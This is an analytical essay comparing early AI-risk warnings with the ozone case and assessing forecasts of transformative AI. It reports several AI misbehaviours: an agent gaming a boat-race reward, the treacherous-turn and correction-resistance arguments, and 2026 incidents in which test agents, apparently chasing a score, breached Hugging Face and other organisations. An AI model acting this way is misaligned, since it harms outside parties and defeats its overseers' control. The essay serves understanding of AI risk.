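The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. It adds the step missing from Good's account by explaining why a machine might resist people who try to correct it, even though nobody gave it a hostile purpose. The weak point is the assumption that advanced AI will pursue a goal this consistently. Nobody could test that assumption in 2008 because no system was capable enough.

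Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, made the case to people who study other disasters. He had found no major earlier works on the subject to cite, which suggests how little had followed from Wiener and Good. He also admitted that AI is the hardest of these risks to discuss. Asteroid impacts have a statistical record, and physicists can use well-confirmed models to rule out some disasters, but AI has neither. Yudkowsky thought this made AI more worrying, and he may well be right, but it also means his warning fails the second test.

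In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments together in one book. The preface compares humanity's possible future with the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves. Much of the book develops older ideas, such as the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. In the timeline, lukeprog finds a version of this idea in a 1977 novel, *The Adolescence of P1*. Bostrom examined such ideas far more thoroughly than earlier writers had, but he still relied on argument and analogy.

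The audience for warnings about AI risk then changed more than the evidence did. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Leading AI researchers signed it, including founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants. Researchers may have been receptive partly because the warnings now fitted their own work. According to *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the field had spent about twenty years on intelligent agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. Omohundro's argument is about such systems. Governments did not yet treat AI risk as their problem.

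### The statements of 2023 and the incidents of 2026

By 2023 some of the missing evidence existed. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race, yet it scored higher than human players. This was a small example of the problem Wiener had illustrated with his bottle factory, and other researchers could reproduce such results. Chatbots had also shown millions of people how fast AI was improving. Nobody had yet seen a system escape control in a way that mattered outside a laboratory.

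In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence didn't explain how AI could cause extinction. It mattered because of who signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That November the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined in the Bletchley Declaration. It stated that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The argument behind these two texts appeared elsewhere, for instance in the paper that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues released as a preprint that autumn.

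Some critics suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful or to burden smaller competitors with regulation. That is a fair reason to give the company signatures less weight, but it does not explain Hinton's, since he had just left Google to speak freely. Manufacturers also rarely sign warnings about their own products. The makers of CFCs, asbestos and leaded petrol responded to early warnings with assurances of safety.

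A new kind of evidence appeared in the summer of 2026, with reports that AI systems had attacked real organisations. In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had likely been responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated independently and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity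 tests* (July 2026).

These incidents support the earlier warnings, with caveats. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. They seem to have pursued the score rather than what it was meant to measure, much as Wiener had feared. Breaking into a company as a means to an end also fits Omohundro's account, but one case cannot show that such tendencies appear in AI of any design. The agents were also being tested on hacking, so they had a reason to hack something, and people who misconfigure a test are partly to blame for a breach. Still, two leading companies acknowledged that their systems had attacked parties not involved in the tests. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks.

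The table applies the tests to each candidate, with the ozone paper in the last row for comparison.

| Candidate | Specific mechanism | Evidence others could check | Taken seriously by people able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Partly | No | No |
| Wiener, 1960 | Yes | Partly: checkers programs | No |
| Good, 1965 | Partly: how machines overtake people | No | No |
| Joy, 2000 | Partly: self-copying | Partly: trend in computing power | No |
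| Omohundro and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2014, and the open letter, 2015 | Yes | No | Partly: researchers and companies |
| Extinction statement and Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, but in separate papers | Partly: misdirected behaviour on a small scale | Yes |
| Incidents of summer 2026 | Partly: they fit earlier accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

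### Which AI warning resembles the 1974 paper?

No AI warning passes all the tests as clearly as Molina and Rowland's did. Omohundro's paper comes closest in its reasoning. Molina and Rowland worked out from known reactions that CFCs would destroy ozone, though no one had yet observed a loss. Before anyone had built an AI system able to resist correction, Omohundro similarly reasoned from the nature of goal-seeking that advanced AI would do so. A sceptical reader could check each step of either argument for errors.

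Molina and Rowland, however, could start from measured quantities, such as the amount of CFCs that industry was releasing, and estimate how much ozone would disappear. Omohundro had no such quantities, so he gave no estimate of how strong the tendencies would be or when they would appear. CFCs were also already in spray cans and refrigerators in 1974, whereas the AI systems he described did not exist. An equally early warning about ozone would have come before chemists developed CFCs for refrigerators in the late 1920s, when governments would have had plenty of time but nothing to ban.

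2023 is a better match for 1974 in terms of the stage the technology had reached. The product was on sale and spreading quickly, and respected scientists said it could do enormous damage, though that damage had not yet been observed. Governments responded within months, but at first only with a declaration.

The incidents of 2026 resemble the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, when people also observed something that had previously rested mainly on theory. The AI evidence is better at establishing the cause, because OpenAI acknowledged its part within weeks, whereas scientists had still not established the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. But it is much weaker evidence of harm, because the attack on Hugging Face was at most a small example of behaviour that might one day cause a disaster, while the ozone hole was the predicted harm itself, over a whole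 continent.

The AI equivalent of the ozone hole would be a much larger loss of control, and a response after that might come too late. Joy warned in 2000 that a society that does the right thing only at the last moment may lose the chance to do it at all. This danger is a reason to accept weaker evidence of AI risk than regulators eventually had of ozone depletion, although some warnings accepted on that basis will turn out to be wrong.

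### The dates to carry forward

The first credible warning about AI risk can reasonably be dated to 2008, 2014 or 2023. The case for 2008 is that published work already explained how an AI system with a harmless goal might escape control and why its makers might be unable to correct it. The case against 2008 is that the warning wasn't yet credible, because a conference paper and a book chapter without data gave ministers and regulators very little to act on.

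The argument for 2014 is that the warning reached people who were building AI, and some of them changed what they worked on or funded. The open letter came a few weeks into 2015, but the book started the discussion, so 2014 is the natural year to use. The date is a compromise, because the evidence was hardly better than in 2008 and governments were not yet involved.

The case for 2023 is that it was the first year in which leading scientists, the main companies and many governments publicly agreed that the danger could be extreme. The usual lags for ozone, acid rain and leaded petrol are counted from warnings that led to a response, and 2023 fits that pattern best. The drawback is that starting in 2023 doesn't count the previous fifteen years as delay, even though the argument was already publicly available. As of 4 December 2026, the time used is 18 years counting from 2008, 12 from 2014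 and 3 from 2023.

These dates mainly concern AI that escapes human control, rather than AI that helps people kill on a large scale. Joy described small groups using knowledge alone to cause mass destruction, but he was thinking mostly of genetic engineering and microscopic machines. The Bletchley Declaration connected this danger to AI by raising concern about biotechnology, so 2023 is also the safest date for the first credible warning about it.

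The earliest plausible date is 1960, when Wiener published his article. It passes slightly more of the tests than the 2008 works do, because Wiener could point to a program that had beaten its programmer. But his warning did not lead to action, and he assumed that a well-chosen purpose would solve the problem. Yandell Henderson's 1925 warning about leaded petrol also failed, so a lag counted from 1960 is better compared with the seventy years for leaded petrol than with the usual thirty.

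If only observed behaviour counts as a credible warning, the latest date for the first AI warning is 2026. By the same standard, the first ozone warning came in 1985, when Farman and his colleagues reported the ozone hole, and the lag to the Montreal Protocol was two years instead of thirteen.

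## What do forecasts of transformative AI before 2030 rest on?

Forecasts of transformative AI before 2030 rest mainly on signs that AI has begun to speed up AI research. I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", but he had no data on it. Some data is now available, most of it from Anthropic. On 5 November 2026 the non-profit METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, brought its expected date for automated AI research forward to 2027.

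### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on a study that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it soon. According to METR's list, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied material including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, counts of code written, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about fifteen key staff, though the most sensitive topics were off limits and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information.

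The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. Since October 2025, this number has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

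These forecasts depend heavily on Anthropic models that nobody outside the company can test. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company had earlier published a figure of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. A lasting increase in speed would bring the arrival of transformative AI forward much more than a single jump would.

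The speed-up figure also depends on what rate of progress counts as normal. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were, for example, 20% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

An index's results also depend on which tests it includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's because it contains more programming and more tasks that AI agents carry out by themselves, whereas mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. He prefers Anthropic's index for this purpose because programming skill is more useful for AI research. That seems reasonable, but an index with more programming might show a doubling even if progress in other areas had hardly changed.

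Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new training method of this kind raises the rate of progress for a time but need not lead to another. AI that improves AI research could keep raising the rate, so the cause of Anthropic's speed-up matters as much as its size.

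### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration comes from AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If so, AI became the main cause only during 2026, which leaves a short record to extrapolate from.

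If progress is running at 1.9 times the normal rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7 times normal. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the true speed-up is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. The lower figure is within the range that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for this year, which was 1.15 to 1.3 according to thezvi. METR's evidence is therefore compatible with a speed-up about as small as Greenblatt expected, although METR considers a much larger one more likely.

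Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the company by the same factor.

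AI can speed up individual researchers much more than it speeds up their projects. In a hypothetical 100-day project, researchers spend 50 days thinking and programming and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researchers twelve times as fast, their part shrinks to about four days and the project takes 54, a little less than twice as fast as before. So a twelvefold gain for individuals could fit METR's estimate for the company. Even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace unless they needed fewer or shorter experiments. The forecasts below depend heavily on whether AI can choose better experiments.

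People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier survey by METR (2026), participants typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered earlier studies in which people gained less from AI than they believed.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress within twelve months. But it says it is not confident in this conclusion, and it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. It also learned that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there are some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

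Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR regrets this.

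There are some reasons to trust that judgement. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Most of those who worked on the study came to believe in one after seeing the data, though some disagreement remained. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weaker evidence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors might welcome news that its research was speeding up. But that news also strengthens the case for regulating the company, so its interests are mixed.

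In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### From a faster pace to a date

The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group had since come to expect this to happen somewhat later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* why METR's report changed their minds. They calculate that if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

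The forecasts cover two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. TED-AI is the closer match for transformative AI, because SAR concerns only one profession. Neither milestone requires companies in other industries to have adopted the technology.

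The group used several methods to date SAR. Most continue a recent trend:

- **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. The forecasters assume that AI keeps improving at the recent, faster rate but does not speed up further, and they extend the trend in a straight line until it reaches SAR.
- **Labour uplift.** They extend the productivity gains that people report, assuming exponential growth. Lifland and colleagues think that the reports may be too optimistic and that exponential growth may be too cautious an assumption.
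- **Automation levels.** They extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out with different degrees of independence.
- **Uplift per index point.** Each additional point on the capability index now seems to increase AI's contribution to research by a larger factor than the last. They assume that this factor keeps rising at a steady rate.
- **Davidson's model.** The researcher Tom Davidson built a simple model of what happens if better software alone, without more chips, can make progress ever faster. It gives superintelligence in about a year, with SAR on the way.
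- **The filtered model.** They take their own, more detailed model and keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste | July 2027, or September, depending on how uncertainty is treated |
| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | December 2027, or July if AI contributed little until a year ago |
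| Davidson's model | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered model | February 2027 (median) |

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected SAR sooner than anyone else in the group, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The end of 2028 was about 26 months away when METR's report came out. If progress is twice as fast as he assumed, that wait would roughly halve to 13 months, moving his 50% date to around the end of 2027. This estimate somewhat overstates the change, because his forecast already allowed for some acceleration, but it assumes no speed-up beyond the doubling.

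Nearly all the methods rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or reports by people who use AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. If Anthropic's index exaggerates progress, several of the dates will be too early. But the first three methods leave out the possibility that more automation will speed up research further, which could make their dates too late.

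Forecasts that extrapolate from the automation of AI research depend heavily on how quickly the last tasks are automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. If the share kept growing at that rate, it would reach 100% early in 2028, or sooner if growth accelerated. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated the company's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. But Claude led this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much each task depended on people. The last tasks may also be much harder to automate than the first quarter.

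The February date needs the most caution. The forecasters produced it by running their model many times with different assumptions and keeping the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Such runs were rare. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, the chance in the model of a speed-up at least that large by then was less than 4%. The forecasters had expected AI's contribution to grow more slowly, so they tried changing individual assumptions and the model's structure to find out where it had gone wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

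A result that seemed so unlikely beforehand could mean that AI is moving faster than expected or that the measurement is wrong. METR itself would not be surprised by a much smaller speed-up, which is a reason to suspect the measurement. Selecting runs that match 1.7 assumes that the estimate is right. The selected runs may also be a poor guide if the true explanation is something the model omits. In the typical selected run, AI already had the research taste of an average researcher by September 2026. McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, though an average human researcher may not make those either.

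When the forecasters required the runs to match one more observation, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, SAR came later. Fewer of the remaining runs had AI's contribution growing as explosively as before.

Every forecaster in the group expects SAR to arrive in 2027. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though the group urges companies and governments to do so. The forecasters warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

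The TED-AI forecast is the weaker of the two. It depends on automated AI research producing, within months, AI that outperforms top experts in virtually every field. Skills in AI research may transfer well to programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In medicine or law, progress may depend on experience and records that AI companies do not have. The METR study measured progress while people still directed the research, so it offers little direct evidence about how fast progress would be once AI directed it.

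Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year in less than three months, largely because of one report. This suggests that another report could easily move it again, in either direction. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its speed of progress, including how it compares with the company's safety thresholds.

### Other early dates

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. Superintelligence, in its usual sense, is a more demanding milestone than TED-AI, so his estimate is not much more cautious than the AI Futures Project's. It is not a median forecast of 2027, since he thinks superintelligence will more likely than not take longer than a year.

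OpenAI is aiming for something closer to SAR by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). According to The Indian Express, the company says it is "making strong progress" towards this. The date is a target rather than a forecast, and a company can set an ambitious target to motivate its staff or impress investors. OpenAI could also meet the target without reaching SAR, since an AI system may do useful research long before a company would prefer it to the best human team.

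These dates are close together but refer to different events. If an automated AI researcher arrived in 2028, transformative AI could follow in the same year, with very fast recursive self-improvement, or many years later, if other kinds of work proved harder to automate.

### Do faster benchmarks mean faster research?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that the companies' own data on real research tasks show much slower growth than benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Benchmark problems usually have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which also makes them easy to train on. Researchers often have to decide which problem to work on, and may not learn for months whether they chose well. If AI improves quickly at problems like those in benchmarks but slowly at this kind of research, the growth rate of test scores could double while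 automated research remained a long way off.

METR says its index's focus on checkable tasks is one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration, and it is less certain how far the speed-up extends to broader, less well-defined work. But it also found signs that the index has sometimes understated growth in practical effects. Anthropic's automation figures also cover real research, and they rose steeply between February and August, but they are inconclusive because they record who led the work rather than how good the results were.

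Defenders of early dates can also reply that slow growth on real tasks may not last. A single uncorrected mistake can make a long task fail, so success rates may stay low for a while and then rise quickly. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, an AI system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of such tasks. At 90% per step it finishes 35%, and at 95% about 60%. Todd reports that many people expect METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete to eventually grow faster and faster, since an AI system that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months.

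This reply is a reason to think AI's performance on real research could catch up with its performance on benchmarks, but not evidence that it will do so in 2027. Some research skills, such as choosing a promising question, may not be a matter of getting more steps right. That skill is close to the research taste on which the AI Futures Project's forecast depends.

Naam's objection therefore weakens the forecasts more than it weakens METR's finding. METR claims that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, and this can be true even if open-ended research is advancing slowly. Forecasting SAR in 2027 from that finding requires assuming that the faster pace carries over to the parts of research that are hardest to test. The early dates are a serious possibility on this evidence, and a response to AI risk should allow for them, but the evidence is too indirect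 and too dependent on one company to treat 2027 as close to settled.

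## What do forecasts for the 2030s to mid-century rest on?

Forecasts of AI milestones between the early 2030s and about 2050 come mainly from surveys of researchers and experienced forecasters. The arguments for such dates come from a smaller group who doubt that AI can speed up its own development for long without more chips, more data or new ideas. The surveys all predate METR's November report on Anthropic, so some respondents might give earlier dates today.

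### The main forecasts

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It published the newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

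The survey's wording affects what this date means. The 2023 round, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes as very similar to the others, asked respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that science would continue without major disruption (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). A large war could therefore delay the real date without making the forecast wrong.

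AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 answers after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. People inside the industry usually expect faster progress than outsiders, so the forecast date would probably be earlier if more of them had taken part.

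The 2042 date also depends on a calculation. Each respondent pairs three years with three probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each answer and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement, so other reasonable choices could give a somewhat different year.

A much bigger problem is that AI Impacts gets far later dates when it asks about jobs instead of tasks. Researchers gave even odds that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, which is 56 years later than their date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a similar gap in the 2023 round, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz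 asked whether respondents really expected people to have such machines and "effectively sit on that for several generations". AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. The question about tasks is closer to transformative AI, but the survey is weak evidence for any particular year because its answer can move by half a century with the wording.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists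 would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The experts gave even odds by 2050 on the condition "if that happens", and they put the chance of it ever happening at 80%. Together, these answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. Under the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which implies about 60% overall. If the probability rises evenly between those two years, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts' forecast seem several years earlier than it was.

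Panellists also had to predict when other panellists would agree, which may be some time after the system exists. Such questions are easy to misread. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its first report on the panel after readers found that it had misread one.

The earliest date of this group comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. In late July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 users was October 2032 for the "first general AI system". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the site's definition too strict because it includes robotics, where progress has been slower, and too lax because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs or have new scientific ideas. The users also seem unusually interested in AI, which may make the date earlier.

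Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known defenders of later dates. His median forecast for full automation is 2040, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | Date of answers | Milestone | Even odds by | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | 2032 | None |
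| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | None stated |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | No major disruption of science |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

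Most of these milestones require more than transformative AI does, so the table's dates are probably somewhat late as forecasts of transformative AI, though nobody has measured how late.

The forecasts also vary widely around the medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's early answers came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The combined forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 round gave even odds by 2047, but also a 10% chance by 2027. People who cite the surveys as a reason not to worry about the next few years rarely mention that 10% chance.

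### Why progress might not feed on itself

The forecasts for 2027 assume that AI will keep accelerating AI research. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), better AI contributes more to research, but each further advance usually takes more research than the last because people find the easier improvements first.

An invented example shows how much depends on which force is stronger. Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of its ability takes twelve months. In the first row below, doubling its ability doubles the research it does per month, but each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months. The other rows change one number each.

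| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Research done per month after each doubling | Months for the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 12, 9, 7, 5 | Under 3 years |
| 3 times | 2 times | 12, 18, 27, 41 | About 8 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 12, 14, 16, 18 | About 5 years |

Automating AI research does not guarantee an explosion. AI does all the research in every row, but progress keeps getting faster only in the first row and slows down in the others.

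The last row shows the case people have in mind when they call computing power a bottleneck. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers still have to wait for experiments, so doubling their ability may produce only a little more useful research unless they also choose better experiments. How much better they could choose is unknown, partly because AI companies own the relevant data. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion between James Tillman and Tom Davidson, includes an argument for making that data public.

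Tillman and Davidson also discuss a difficulty that good judgement might not overcome, which is that some of the most valuable inventions in AI only help at large scale. Examples are the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and "mixture of experts", in which a model uses only part of itself for each input. An automated researcher limited to small experiments might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. Fewer, larger experiments would help, but the researcher could then test fewer ideas.

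They disagree about how far software alone could go. One estimate, which extends a known relationship between a model's size, training data and performance, implies that an ideal brain would be as small as a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Tillman doubts this estimate, and it does seem to apply the formula far beyond the range where anyone has tested it. If the room for improvement is much smaller, the doublings could stop early even if they start quickly.

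Progress would continue even with a weak feedback loop, because companies are still buying more chips and human researchers still have ideas. But its pace would depend on how fast people build factories and power stations, and dates in the 2030s or 2040s follow fairly naturally from that.

### Tasks that are hard to practise

AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. A company can have a model write and solve thousands of maths problems, then train the next model on the correct solutions. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, this method has worked well for mathematics and programming. It is much harder to use for managing a hospital ward, where the results of a decision may take months to appear and nobody can repeat the situation a million times.

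People get around this problem by learning from a few examples. The article argues that AI will probably need new methods to do the same. Optimists expect automated researchers to find those methods within months, because the search is a programming problem. So the disagreement about data depends partly on the earlier one about research. If AI research accelerates sharply, a shortage of data may not last long. Davidson likewise thinks a data shortage would not stop an intelligence explosion.

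Patel takes the objection seriously but still expects superintelligence by 2030. For a year and a half he argued that current models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) answers skeptical readers, including one who uses AI every day in his job and writes that "this is not what I am seeing at all". That is fair evidence about current products, but weaker evidence of what AI companies will have in two or three years.

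Physical work raises a separate difficulty. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines are often good at things people find hard, such as chess, and bad at things a small child does without thinking, such as picking up a toy. Erdil argued in 2025 that this would hold AI back once companies tried to use it as an independent worker. The paradox is a strong reason to expect full automation to take longer, but a weaker reason to expect transformative AI to take longer, since AI could speed up science while people did the physical work.

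### Are language models the wrong path?

A more radical reason to forecast late dates is that companies may be improving a kind of system that can never reach human level. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for years that a system trained mainly to predict text does not learn, as animals do, how the physical world works, and so cannot plan reliably. On this view, progress will level off until someone invents a different approach. *From AGI to ASI* also takes seriously the possibility that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade.

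Many researchers share at least part of this view. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026, and 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. For superintelligence, 70% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

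But AGI could need a breakthrough and still arrive soon. In the same survey, 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% in three to five, or 66% in all. Since 52% thought AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must have held both views. The sample is small, and the definition was loose enough for a fifth of the respondents to think AGI had arrived. Still, some researchers evidently expect breakthroughs to come quickly. The reasoning models that sped up progress after 2024 also came from a new training method, which companies quickly put to use.

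### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo part

On 27 November 2026 Patel published a conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both believe that the world could change drastically and that governments have no adequate plan. They disagree mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

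Kokotajlo's reasoning goes in steps:

1. Companies will soon automate AI research completely. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, but could accept 2028 or 2029.
2. Research will then accelerate, probably by a lot.
3. The faster research will remove the remaining weaknesses of AI, such as its need for far more data than people use.
4. The result is AI that learns quickly from any kind of experience and outperforms the top human experts.

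Erdil objects mainly to the second step. He describes a "software-only singularity" as a feedback loop in which AI uses a fixed supply of chips and data ever more efficiently, and which lasts long enough to produce about ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence so far is too weak to make this likely, and gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years.

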